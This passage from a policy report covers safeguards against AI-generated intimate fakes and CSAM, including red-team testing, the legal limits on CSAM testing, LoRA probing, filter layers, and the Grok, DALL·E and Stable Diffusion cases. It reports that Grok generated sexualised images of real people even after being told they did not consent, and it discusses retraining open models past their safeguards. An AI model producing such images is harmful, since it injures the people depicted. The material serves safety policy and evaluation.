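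The duty has exceptions for tools that only assist with standard editing, for changes that don't substantially alter the user's material, and for some uses in criminal investigations. Correcting the colours in a photograph would probably fall under an exception, but adding a person who wasn't there would not. The Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to Article 50, so developers of open models have to comply too.

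Jarovsky notes that systems on the European market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The maximum fine for most companies is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies and those just above the small-business limit, it is whichever is lower. The ban on intimate fakes applies the lower figure only to small companies.

A person looking at a picture cannot see a machine-readable mark. The mark is useful to the public only if a website or app runs the detector and displays the result.

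### Leaving out photo editing

A developer can also build a capable model but not offer its most dangerous function. For non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), that function is editing uploaded photographs of real people. A generator that accepts only text can't draw a particular classmate, because it has no information about her appearance. Kamachee and colleagues describe how, in the autumn of 2022, new tools let people adapt generators with a handful of photographs, which widened the range of possible victims from celebrities to almost anyone with pictures online. A hosted service's editing function makes it even easier to target such people, as the misuse of Grok showed.

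Leaving out photo editing therefore stops users from altering photographs they supply, a problem that neither filtering nor erasure deals with well. The European ban also lists a system's user-facing functions among the things that can make abuse foreseeable, so a service without uploads is easier to defend. But removing uploads doesn't stop users from requesting fakes of celebrities whom the model can depict from their names alone, or sexual pictures of children who don't exist. Erasing names could help with the fakes of celebrities, but the developer still needs other safeguards against the sexual pictures of children.

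It also works far better on a hosted model than on an open one, because users of a hosted model can't add functions that the developer doesn't offer. With an open model, anyone who has the weights can write software that adds photo editing, and other people can then use it without any technical skill. A developer of open models can still decline to train or publish a version specialised in editing, which would make good results harder to get.

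Many ordinary users would be worse off. People edit photographs of real people to restore a damaged wedding picture, remove a stranger from a holiday snapshot or put a neutral background behind a job applicant. Clothes shops can show customers how a jacket would look on them, and satirists put politicians in absurd scenes. Conventional photo software can do much of this, but it takes more time and skill, so some people would no longer be able to make these edits.

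A developer can reduce this loss by blocking only some edits. It could allow edits only to pictures without people, or let users change the background but not the body or clothing. The first option requires a program that reliably detects people. The second keeps most of the harmless uses, but the developer has to make sure that the model leaves the person unchanged. Asking users to confirm that they have permission is the weakest option, because someone willing to make a fake nude of a classmate will also lie about having permission.

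For a hosted service whose customers mainly want illustrations, leaving out edits to photographs of people probably prevents a good deal of abuse while removing little that those customers would use. A company that sells portrait retouching needs this feature, so it has to rely on checking each request and each result.

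## Testing before release

A developer that has filtered its data, altered its model or left out a function still has to measure how often the generator produces forbidden pictures, how skewed its pictures of people are, and how often it copies its training data. Stereotypes and copies are fairly easy to count in pictures generated from ordinary requests. Testing for forbidden pictures requires red-teaming, in which testers act like someone determined to get them.

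### Testing what users will actually get

Creţu and colleagues describe misuse as a four-step game that also works as a test plan. The tester retrains the model or leaves it as it is, chooses a request, generates a picture, and judges whether it is of the forbidden kind.

Users of a hosted model can normally only enter a prompt and perhaps upload a photograph. The developer should therefore test the complete service with its safety filters on, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model or a filter. If the service offers fine-tuning, the test has to include that too.

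A developer releasing open weights has to test the model without its safety filter, and again after fine-tuning. It should try several ways of fine-tuning, since a protection that withstands one may fail against another. A cautious developer of a hosted model would also run these tests, because weights can leak.

The same model can do well when tested through a hosted service with a filter and badly when tested without one. Suppose the model produces a forbidden picture in 20% of attempts, and the service's filter catches 99% of those. A user of the hosted version would need about 1,500 attempts for a 95% chance of getting a forbidden picture, while someone who has the weights and runs the model without the filter would need 14.

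One success proves that the model can produce the picture, but failures are much weaker evidence that it can't, because nobody can try every request. By the formula for the number of attempts a user needs, a thousand failures in a row show, with 95% confidence, that a user who asks in the same way needs at least a thousand attempts. A user who thinks of a better way to ask may need fewer.

### When the test is a crime

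A developer can test for fake intimate pictures of adults using photographs of consenting volunteers, but nobody's consent makes testing for CSAM by trying to generate it lawful. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, note that such attempts are illegal in several jurisdictions, including the United States, whatever the tester's intention and even if they fail. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026) finds that under German law the people responsible for a model, as well as its users, may face criminal consequences when it generates such material.

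The Tech Coalition, an industry group, wants testers to imitate real offenders while staying within the law (*How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*). Testers can't fully do both when testing for CSAM. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, says they work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders do not (Mithani, 2025, *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*). Even a lawful test for adult nudity carries some risk, since the model may generate an image of someone who looks under 18.

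Developers can test a model with a harmless stand-in for illegal content, as Creţu and colleagues did with children wearing glasses. Stand-ins are most useful for comparing two versions of a model, for example before and after filtering. They are much weaker evidence of the absolute risk, because nobody can lawfully check whether the stand-in is easier or harder to generate than the illegal content.

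Another approach is to test the two components of CSAM separately. The child-protection organisation Thorn suggests treating a model as capable of producing sexual pictures of children if it can draw a child and can draw a nude adult. In most places, a developer can legally check for both abilities. For open weights, the developer can also remove one of them and test whether fine-tuning on lawful pictures restores it.

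The component test errs on the side of caution, because models combine some things much better than others. It also can't rank models, since two generators that can draw both components get the same result even if one combines them readily and the other almost never does. If a model fails to draw one of the components, that is some reassurance, but Mithani reports doubts that removing components fully prevents the combination.

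### Assessment without generating pictures

Suriyakumar and colleagues tried to detect a harmful ability from a model's inner workings. They studied LoRAs, small add-on files that store the changes made by fine-tuning, to find out whether somebody had trained one directly on CSAM. People share these files on distribution platforms and combine them with a full generator.

Their method, Gaussian probing, has four steps:

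1. Combine the add-on with the generator it belongs to.
2. Feed in random noise, with no request, and let the model run through its usual noise-removing steps.
3. Record the signals in some of the model's inner layers and average them. The program never turns the result into a picture.
4. Give the averages to a simple classifier, which has learned from add-ons of known types.

The average is

Φ(Δ) = (1 / mT) · Σ_j Σ_t H_t(Δ, ν_j)

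Here Δ is the add-on, ν_j is one of m noise samples, and H_t is the signal in the chosen layers at step t of T. An add-on trained on one kind of picture shifts these signals in a characteristic direction, even when the model starts from noise alone.

The researchers tested the method on add-ons for three generators, including about 1,000 harmless and adult add-ons from a public platform. Authorised organisations kept the CSAM add-ons throughout, and the researchers never possessed them or any abuse images. The last column below shows the lowest true detection rate consistent, at 95% confidence, with catching every add-on in such a small sample.

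| Generator | CSAM add-ons | Caught | Harmless add-ons wrongly flagged | Detection rate could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | All | Under 1% | 85% |
| SDXL | 34 | All | Under 1% | 92% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | All | 4.21% | 96% |

These results are very good for a method that doesn't examine any images, but Suriyakumar and colleagues warn against reading them as near-perfect detection in practice. The higher error rate on FLUX may have to do with the number of noise samples. They used only four there, compared with 512 on the other two models, for security reasons and to save computing.

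The classifier also flagged 1.90% of the adult add-ons for FLUX. Some of these flags may be correct, since the add-ons' makers could have trained them partly on abuse pictures.

Even a low error rate produces many false alarms on a large platform. Suppose people upload 100,000 harmless add-ons for FLUX and 100 made for CSAM. The classifier would flag all 100, along with about 4,200 harmless ones. Moderators could not check the flagged add-ons by generating pictures, because that could be a crime. They would have to rely on other evidence, such as the file's description and who uploaded it.

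The researchers also compared their method, Gaussian probing, with a simpler one that uses the numbers in the add-on directly. They tested both on adult content, scoring each by the chance that it ranks a random adult add-on above a random harmless one. The two worked about equally well at first, with scores of 0.924 for Gaussian probing and 0.920 for the simpler method. After the researchers disguised the add-ons without changing what they do, Gaussian probing scored 0.943 and the simpler method scored 0.832. This test covered one kind of disguise, and the researchers call for tests against others.

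The main limitation for a developer about to release a new generator is that the researchers tested the method only on add-ons. They leave open whether it could work on a complete model that nobody has fine-tuned. The method also misses abilities that arise when users combine several add-ons. At present it suits platforms that screen uploads, and perhaps developers that offer fine-tuning as a service. A developer cannot use it to determine whether a new model could produce CSAM, or how easily someone could retrain the model to do so.

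### Legal permission to test

Britain has created a legal way to test whether AI models can generate child abuse material, though testers probably can't use it yet. In November 2025, PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* reported that developers could be criminally liable for creating such material even in a safety test. It named AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation among the bodies the government wanted to authorise.

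Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, lets a government minister create a defence for authorised testers. The section covers testing whether a technology could be used to create forbidden material, so it can apply to an ordinary image generator as well as to one built for abuse. The offences to which the defence can apply include making indecent pictures of children and creating fake intimate images of adults. The minister can charge fees, attach conditions to an authorisation and withdraw it.

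But the section only lets the minister make regulations, and none appear to exist so far. Testers have no new defence until the minister makes regulations and authorises those testers. A British developer that deliberately generated CSAM in a test today would still risk prosecution.

The same Act contains the offence proposed in 2025 for image generators made or adapted for CSAM, which carries a maximum sentence of five years but was not yet in force in August 2026. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse. That should reassure developers of general models. It is less reassuring for a tester who fine-tunes a model towards CSAM to find out whether it resists, because the offence covers adapting a model for that use. Parliament evidently foresaw this, since the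 offence is on the list of those the testing defence can cover.

The United States had no federal protection for adversarial testers when Mithani wrote in September 2025. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing CSAM, but a state can't exempt anyone from federal law. In *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI*, OpenAI was still asking in April 2026 for clear federal protection, and similar state protection, for good-faith tests that involve images.

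Pfefferkorn would prefer a narrow federal statute. The Justice Department could act faster by publishing a letter promising not to prosecute good-faith testers, much as it did for computer security researchers in 2022, but a later administration could withdraw the letter. Private agreements between the department and individual companies would leave out everyone else.

An offender could abuse such protection by posing as a tester. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting it to a company's employees and contractors. That would make abuse harder, but it would also exclude independent researchers, who have the least reason to play down a bad result. The British system of individual authorisation could include them, if ministers choose to. Such protection also faces political resistance in Congress, where Pfefferkorn has heard the objection that safer testing would merely help large technology companies.

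Two bills now before Congress address related problems. The *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* would limit liability for companies that screen their training data for CSAM, according to Congress.wiki's summary. The *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a Senate bill, would have NIST, the federal standards agency, develop benchmarks and tests for synthetic CSAM and intimate images, according to PolicyRisk's page on the bill. A benchmark would help developers compare models, but it wouldn't by itself make a forbidden test lawful.

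Until the law changes, American developers depend on outside partners. According to Mithani, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children is the only group with federal authorisation to handle CSAM. Even Thorn, which specialises in the subject, has to wait for authorised partners to report when one of its detection models performs badly. A Thorn engineer said it would do more red-teaming if it knew which parts were legally risky.

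### What developers report

Few developers publish tests of what their models can do after fine-tuning. Kamachee and colleagues examined ten popular open-weight video models and found that none of the developers had reported such a test. These tests matter most for open-weight models, since people can fine-tune them freely.

There seems to be no comparable count for image models, but the best-known early releases differed sharply in how much testing their developers reported. OpenAI reported internal tests and independent red-teaming for DALL·E 2, a hosted model. Stability AI published the weights of the first Stable Diffusion, which let users do more with it than they could with DALL·E 2, but reported no red-teaming for sexual content or intimate fakes. It had run a beta test with selected users, though apparently not to look for this kind of abuse.

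A developer that reports no tests may still have run them. Mithani notes that few companies publicly discuss red-teaming for CSAM, possibly because they fear legal trouble. Meta and Microsoft committed in 2024 to principles drawn up by Thorn that include such red-teaming, and Anthropic said that its own experts test for child sexual exploitation material, without explaining how. The legal risk is a good reason to say little about CSAM, but not to stay silent about adult nudity, which developers in most Western countries can lawfully test for, including after fine-tuning.

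### Setting a release rule in advance

A developer should decide what result would stop the release before it sees any results. Otherwise it can set the limit wherever the model happens to pass. Creţu and colleagues propose a limit based on time:

t₁ + t₂ · Q ≥ t_max

Here t₁ is the time to retrain the model, t₂ is the time to generate and check one picture, and Q is the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of success. The developer chooses t_max, the minimum time that misuse must take. Creţu and colleagues give 20 years as an example.

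On a hosted model without fine-tuning, t₁ is zero. One of their filtered models required 12 attempts, which would take two minutes if we assume ten seconds per attempt. For misuse to take a week of uninterrupted trying, Q would have to exceed 60,000, so the developer would need to run about 60,000 test attempts with no successes. Software can generate and judge that many pictures, but people have to check how often it misses something.

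Retraining a model with open weights usually takes less than an hour, so the model can't meet even a one-day limit unless it resists retraining. Creţu and colleagues want successful retraining to take about as much effort as training a model from scratch. No published protection for image generators has been shown to make retraining nearly that hard. A developer that adopted this standard would probably have to host most general-purpose generators rather than release their weights.

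The formula also assumes that each offender works alone. Once one person retrains a model and shares it, t₁ is zero for everyone who downloads it. The limit for open weights should therefore reflect what a skilled and patient person could do, even if most users are less skilled and patient.

A written rule could look like this, with numbers that are only examples:

| | Hosted model | Open weights |
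|---|---|---|
| Forbidden outputs | Intimate pictures of volunteers; lawful stand-ins for CSAM | The same, plus the return of any component the developer removed |
| What to test | The whole service, filters on | The weights alone, without filters |
| Retraining | Whatever the service offers | Several methods, up to 100 processor-hours each |
| Limit | No success in 60,000 attempts | No success in 1,000 attempts after each method |
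| If the model fails | Repair and test again | Do not publish the weights |

The limit on attempts is lower for open weights because the tester has to repeat them after every round of retraining. A model that passes would still not be safe against someone who retrains it for longer than the tester did. The developer should publish the amount of retraining used in the test along with the result, so that others can judge how much protection the test demonstrates. In Europe, this record could also help the developer show that its safeguards were adequate.

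Someone must have the power to stop the release, and it shouldn't be the manager whose product would be delayed. That power could go to a safety team that reports directly to the board, or to an outside tester whose contract guarantees that a failed test blocks publication. If the company's leaders can overrule the decision, they should have to give written reasons before anyone outside the company receives the model. This matters most for open weights, which the developer can't recall after release.

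## Offering the model only as a hosted service

A generator that would fail a release test as open weights may still pass as a hosted model, because the developer can check each request before generating an image and check the image before the user sees it. These checks are part of the service, not the model, so the developer has to pay for them as long as the service runs and can quickly tighten or drop any of them.

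### What happens to a request

A hosted service usually requires users to open an account first. Email addresses are free, so requiring one does little more than slow down people who open accounts in bulk. A payment card ties the account more firmly to a person and gives the police something to trace. But the operator can't tell from an account whether the person in an uploaded photograph agreed to its use, and banned users can open new accounts. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes a team that looks for banned users who have returned.

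Next, software checks the text of the request. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI used both a classifier and lists of forbidden terms. This check takes little computing and stops blatant requests before the service generates a picture. It misses requests that describe a forbidden picture in innocent words, a problem OpenAI found in early versions of DALL·E 3. The service can also check pictures that users upload. OpenAI compares uploads with fingerprints of known abuse images and runs a classifier from Thorn to look for new ones.

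Many services then pass the request to a language model, which writes the description that the generator receives. The language model handles context better than a word list does, and it can refuse the request or change it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a request for Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach in Hawaii became a request for "a political leader" doing the same. This step can't stop the generator from drawing a famous face that nobody named, as an early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes did.

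Checking the finished picture catches some of what the text checks miss, because it doesn't depend on how the user worded the request. OpenAI first trained a classifier for sexual content on pictures labelled according to the requests that produced them, but many labels were wrong because requests that sound forbidden often produce harmless pictures. After correcting many of the labels, OpenAI still had to deal with pictures in which only a small area was offensive. It took harmless pictures, replaced a fifth of each with part of a sexual one, and trained the classifier on the results. It also made versions with a harmless patch in the same place, so that the classifier wouldn't just learn to detect pasted rectangles.

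Over the whole series of improvements, the classifier's detection rate on 64 difficult pictures rose from 1.6% to 78.1%, and its false positive rate on another test set fell from 22.3% to 10.4%. The final version still missed about a fifth of the difficult pictures and flagged about a tenth of the harmless ones in the other set.

If the checks made their mistakes independently, the share of forbidden requests that got through would be

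(1 − c₁) · (1 − c₂) · (1 − c₃)

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the shares that the word check, the language model and the picture check catch. With shares of 80%, 50% and 90%, only 1% would get through. Real checks do worse than this, since a request that fools the word check will often fool the language model as well. Both of them read the same text. The picture check examines something else, so an operator that can afford only one good layer should probably choose that one.

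The service can record the request, any picture and the account, whether or not its checks block the request. The operator can use this log to find patterns that no single request reveals, such as one user trying a dozen versions of the same forbidden idea, and to search for earlier cases after learning of a new kind of misuse. The log can't show where a picture went after the user saved it. At OpenAI, people review material only after a classifier has flagged it, so they may never see abuse that the classifiers miss, even though it is in the log.

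Finally, the operator can suspend the account and report the user. In 2025 OpenAI's stated policy was to ban anyone who uploaded or requested CSAM and report them to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such cases. If the user came through another company's app, OpenAI notified that company and cut off its access if the problem persisted. Suspension happens after the attempt, which has sometimes already caused harm. These measures protect adults depicted in fake nudes less well, because American law requires no comparable report and the victim may never find out.

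### How OpenAI opened DALL·E 2

OpenAI opened DALL·E 2 in stages during 2022, and its rules on realistic faces changed along the way.

| 2022 | Who could use it | Rule on realistic faces | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | A small group of trusted users | Users were not to share them | To learn what the model could and couldn't do |
| May | Up to 1,000 more people a week | The same | Early use had helped improve the safety system |
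| June and July | More testers, then a million people from the waiting list | Invented people allowed; no uploads of realistic faces, no public figures | New safeguards against deceptive pictures |
| September | Anyone, without a waiting list | Users could upload and edit real faces | New techniques for detecting misuse and responding to it |

By mid-May, users had made more than 3 million pictures, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). OpenAI said its system had flagged less than 0.05% of the pictures that people downloaded or shared, and reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations. Even if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million, that would be at most 1,500 flagged pictures and 450 confirmed violations, few enough for people to review individually. The low rate is weak evidence of how the general public would use the system, because OpenAI had picked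 the first users for being trustworthy.

The rules on faces were meant to prevent fraud and political fakes. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* reports that OpenAI lifted its block on faces once it believed it could stop users from generating public figures. OpenAI kept rejecting uploads with realistic faces, which its *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes as a precaution against deceptive content. For the July opening, it added techniques to keep the model from generating photorealistic faces of real people, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta*.

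In September OpenAI allowed the uploads after all. It credited "new detection and response techniques" in an email to users, quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people’s faces* (2022). The email also gave reasons for wanting the change: people missed trying hairstyles on themselves and editing the backgrounds of family photographs, and a reconstructive surgeon had been using DALL·E to show patients what to expect.

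Those are good uses, and OpenAI took the steps in a sensible order. It learned how people misused the model while few had access, and it could have reversed any step. But it published no error rates for the new techniques and had named no condition in advance for allowing face uploads, so outsiders couldn't judge whether September was too early. Stability AI had released the weights of Stable Diffusion in August, and competition may have hurried OpenAI, although the dates alone can't prove it.

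### Famous people and living artists

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI again refused requests for pictures of public figures, citing misinformation and lack of consent. In an early trial with more than 100,000 requests, about 3,500 pictures showed a public figure. OpenAI responded by refusing such requests, blocking more names, and using a classifier to detect famous faces in finished pictures.

It then tested the whole service in two ways. The first test used 500 invented requests for public figures. The early version had shown a public figure in 2.5% of its pictures, and the final version showed none. The second test used 500 requests from the trial that had seemed likely to produce a famous face. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them and the image system another 29.0%. About 0.7% still produced a public figure, and the rest produced pictures without one. At that rate, a user would need roughly 430 attempts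 for a 95% chance of success, far more than the dozen or so that Creţu and colleagues measured for filtered data alone. Their test concerned a different kind of picture, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale.

OpenAI also refused requests for pictures in the style of a living artist and kept a list of names to enforce this. Users could still ask for pictures inspired by dead artists such as Picasso. The rule gives living artists some protection against users copying their style by name, but the model has still learned from any of their pictures that were in the training data.

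In March 2025 OpenAI loosened several of these rules when it added a new image generator to ChatGPT. Users could make pictures of adult public figures, unless those figures had asked OpenAI to be left out. Users could also generate hateful symbols for educational purposes, as long as the picture didn't endorse them. The generator still refused requests for the styles of living artists, but it allowed the styles of studios, and within days people had posted large numbers of pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli.

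Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, published the company's argument. She wrote that blanket refusals are easy to defend but block satire, teaching and uses that nobody at the company has thought of. She wanted OpenAI to concentrate on preventing real-world harm, and did not think employees of an AI company should decide what other people may create. An opt-out also spared OpenAI from deciding who is famous enough to protect.

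The point about satire is strong, since newspapers have drawn politicians without permission for centuries. The opt-out is weaker because, like the registers for artists, it requires people to know about it and act first, and a local councillor is much less likely to do so than a film star. The argument also depends on the other layers, because a service can safely let users generate pictures of a senator only if it reliably refuses to generate nude ones.

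### Grok

Grok, xAI's chatbot, is built into the social network X and is also available as a separate app and website. In late December 2025, X users began asking it to undress people in photographs that others had posted on X, and Grok published the results there.

*The New York Times* estimated that Grok posted 4.4 million pictures in the nine days from 31 December, up from about 310,000 in the previous nine days, and that at least 1.8 million were sexualised pictures of women. That averages over 8,000 an hour, more than the hourly peak that Kamachee and colleagues cite. Their figure was probably an undercount or based on a narrower definition.

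The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised pictures in eleven days, including 23,000 that showed children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, calls those 23,000 pictures CSAM. Some of them could be, but the Center also counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear, which is broader than most legal definitions. Even if both estimates were several times too high, the scale of abuse would still exceed what any earlier hosted image service is known to have caused.

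Elon Musk first responded publicly that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This approach relies entirely on suspension and reporting after the picture is public. On 9 January 2026, X restricted Grok's image replies to paying subscribers. The company argued that payment would make abusers easier to identify, and a paywall does deter casual users. But subscribers could still make the same pictures, and non-subscribers could use the separate app, which X had left open.

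Several days later X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. Reuters tested this with photographs of its own reporters and their colleagues. Grok produced sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January, often after the reporters told it that the person did not consent. The reporters made nearly the same requests of chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta, which all declined.

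All four companies ran hosted models and could have blocked these requests. They differed in the rules they had set and how seriously they enforced them. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. xAI had also advertised a "spicy" mode for its generator. Keeping the weights private gave xAI the means to prevent this abuse, but the company also had to be willing to use them.

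The problem continued after January. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) describes a June investigation that still found sexualised deepfakes on Grok's platform. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), which credits the investigation to *Wired*, reports that there were dozens, depicting celebrities and an American elected official. A service that blocks new pictures also has to find and delete those it already hosts.

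### What regulators did about Grok

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January, and regulators elsewhere opened investigations. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it four days to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. Ofcom opened a formal case on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

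Ofcom could investigate X but not xAI, because the Act deals mainly with content that spreads between users. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) explains that the Act gives Ofcom limited power over pictures that a standalone chatbot creates. The separate app, which X's paywall had left open, was therefore largely outside Ofcom's powers. Britain's data protection regulator opened its own investigation, which does cover xAI.

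In February and March, Ofcom audited X and Grok using accounts its researchers controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert. It found that accounts that had not proved their age could access some pornography on X, though this had little to do with Grok, and X fixed it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that in October the regulator set aside the duties that specifically protect children from harmful content, to concentrate on illegal content. It had not yet found any breach by X.

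The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which makes very large platforms assess and reduce the risks of their services. It wrote in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that the risks "seem to have materialised". Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one of them classed the spread of CSAM as a low risk. She argues that X had no right to leave Grok out, because it is either part of X or closely tied to it. Her argument was still unanswered in early December. At that point the Commission's investigation remained open, and the EU's separate ban on nudification had just begun to apply.

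Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*, reports that victims have also gone to court, alleging that Grok made naked images from photographs of them as children. SpaceX, which took over xAI in February, put its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market listing documents, according to Clubic. Legal risks that large may influence other operators sooner than regulators do. Legal and regulatory pressure came too late for the people whose pictures were circulating in the first week of January, and only xAI could have stopped the pictures at the source.

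### OpenAI's child-safety tools of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether a picture is CSAM and whether AI generated it. Services need such a classifier because fingerprint checks can't recognise new pictures. OpenAI trained and tested its classifier with help from NCMEC.

In a test on user-uploaded pictures, the new classifier flagged 48% fewer images than OpenAI's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 pictures, 300 of them abusive. The new one would flag 520 and still find about 300, so the share of correct flags would rise from 30% to about 58%. Reviewers would look at about half as many pictures, and fewer innocent users would have a stranger examine their photographs.

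Results elsewhere varied with the kind of service. At Fal, which hosts image generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. At another company, a quarter of flagged cases led to a ban. The tool is free, but ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) says that an organisation must be able to review flagged pictures and report them to NCMEC before it gets access. ROOST offers free software for both, which helps small services that could not build their own.

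OpenAI also published the classifier's weaknesses. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that it caught 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3% for other groups. This is a serious failing, but they praise OpenAI for publishing the figures, since the makers of rival classifiers don't publish theirs and nobody can tell whether their classifiers are better or worse.

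The same release added warnings to ChatGPT for people who try to find abuse material. ChatGPT interrupts them, explains the consequences and points them to specialist help. OpenAI then deletes the conversation from the user's account and pauses access for 24 hours. Repeated attempts can lead to longer pauses, a permanent ban or a report to the authorities. Organisations that work with offenders helped design this process. A warning may stop someone who is only starting to look, whereas an immediate ban would probably send them to another service. But it also gives a more determined person a second try, so the success of the process depends heavily on how well OpenAI tells the two apart.

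Hosting a model does not prevent all misuse. In October 2026, researchers found that people could still bypass the safeguards of current hosted image models.

### The price of keeping control

The main argument for hosting is that the operator can notice a mistake and correct it for every user at once. In February 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot answered requests for German soldiers of 1943 with pictures of people of various ethnicities, probably because of an adjustment meant to make its pictures of people more diverse. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

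The same episode shows a drawback of hosting, since Google had changed what millions of people got without telling them. They found out only because the result was absurd, and a subtler change could go unnoticed for years. OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting requests to DALL·E 3 can change their meaning and add people the user didn't ask for.

A company can also use its control to censor. In 2023 *The Washington Post* reported that Midjourney let users make fun of other world leaders but blocked pictures of Xi Jinping. Its founder, David Holz, had said he wanted people in China to have access to the service and considered that more important than allowing satire of Xi. A private company may make that choice, and users who dislike it can switch to a service with different rules. But that freedom helps abusers as much as satirists, as Grok's popularity in January showed. Operators could make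 refusals easier to accept by publishing their rules, disclosing when they change a user's request, and allowing appeals.

Logs are useful only if they record what people do, so they reduce privacy. Someone who asks a generator to illustrate a miscarriage or a religious doubt, or who uploads a family photograph, leaves a record with the company. The company may not be free to delete it. In 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including deleted ones, as possible evidence in a copyright case. Keeping logs for only a few weeks and letting human reviewers read only what a classifier has flagged would limit the intrusion, but it would also leave less evidence when a victim comes forward after a year. A service that edits photographs of real people has a stronger reason to keep records than one that draws only cartoons.

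Hosting also lets a few companies set the rules, and their owners can change them. A change can suddenly remove a function that a business depends on or a protection against intimate fakes. The Grok episode is the best evidence for this concern. Private control isn't always bad, since the three rival chatbots refused the same requests, but users and victims had no say in which kind of operator they got. Law can set a minimum standard, although the responses of Ofcom and the Commission show that it works slowly.

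Outside researchers can test what a hosted service produces, as Reuters did with a few accounts and some photographs. They can't examine the training data, try fine-tuning unless the operator sells it, or repeat a test after the operator has replaced the model. They may also lose their accounts for testing the service. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen, who had shown that its generator reproduced scenes from films. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues therefore asked AI companies to promise not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith. This promise would place very little burden on an operator and would cover most tests other than those for CSAM.

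## Releasing the weights

A developer that publishes its weights gives up the accounts, filters and logs of a hosted service. Stability AI, a London start-up, published the weights of the first Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022, and both sides of the argument over open image generators still cite that release.

### Stable Diffusion in August 2022

University researchers in Munich and employees of Runway, a video software company, developed the model using computing power supplied by Stability AI. Before the release, Stability AI let more than 10,000 testers use a hosted version, which by the company's own count produced 1.7 million images a day. The published weights ran on an ordinary gaming computer.

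Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, gave a political reason for openness. He told *The New York Times* that he trusted people and the community more than a central, unelected body controlling such powerful technology. He told *The Verge* that users were responsible for behaving ethically and legally, and that he expected bad uses to be a very small share. But even one abusive picture in a thousand would have meant 1,700 a day among the testers alone. Openness was also good for business. Stability AI planned to sell hosted access and custom models, and in October 2022 it raised $101 million.

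The model came with a licence, a user agreement and a safety filter. The licence allowed commercial use but forbade harming minors, harassing people and several other things, and anyone who shared the model or an altered version had to pass on these restrictions. It also reserved a right to restrict misuse remotely, although nothing in the downloaded files made that possible. Like any licence for open weights, it was hard to enforce. The filter compared each finished picture with a list of sexual concepts, and users could switch it off.

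Kamachee and colleagues conclude that these measures were not a substantial barrier to making intimate fakes. They contrast the release with DALL·E 2, which OpenAI hosted. They know of no evidence that anyone used DALL·E 2 on a large scale to make intimate fakes of particular people, although some sexual content got past OpenAI's filters too. The two models differed in more than access, since OpenAI had also filtered its training data much more strictly.

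By October 2022 Stability AI had become more cautious and was holding back version 1.5. Its chief information officer, Daniel Jeffries, wrote that regulators and the public wanted the company to do more to prevent illegal uses. But Runway also had the weights, and it published version 1.5 on Hugging Face. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take the model down, then withdrew the request. Runway deleted its page in August 2024 without a public explanation, but other people had copies and uploaded them to Hugging Face again.

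### The case for open weights

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, who devised the questions about marginal risk, argue that open models speed up science, make AI more transparent, reduce a few companies' control of the market and let more people decide what a model may do.

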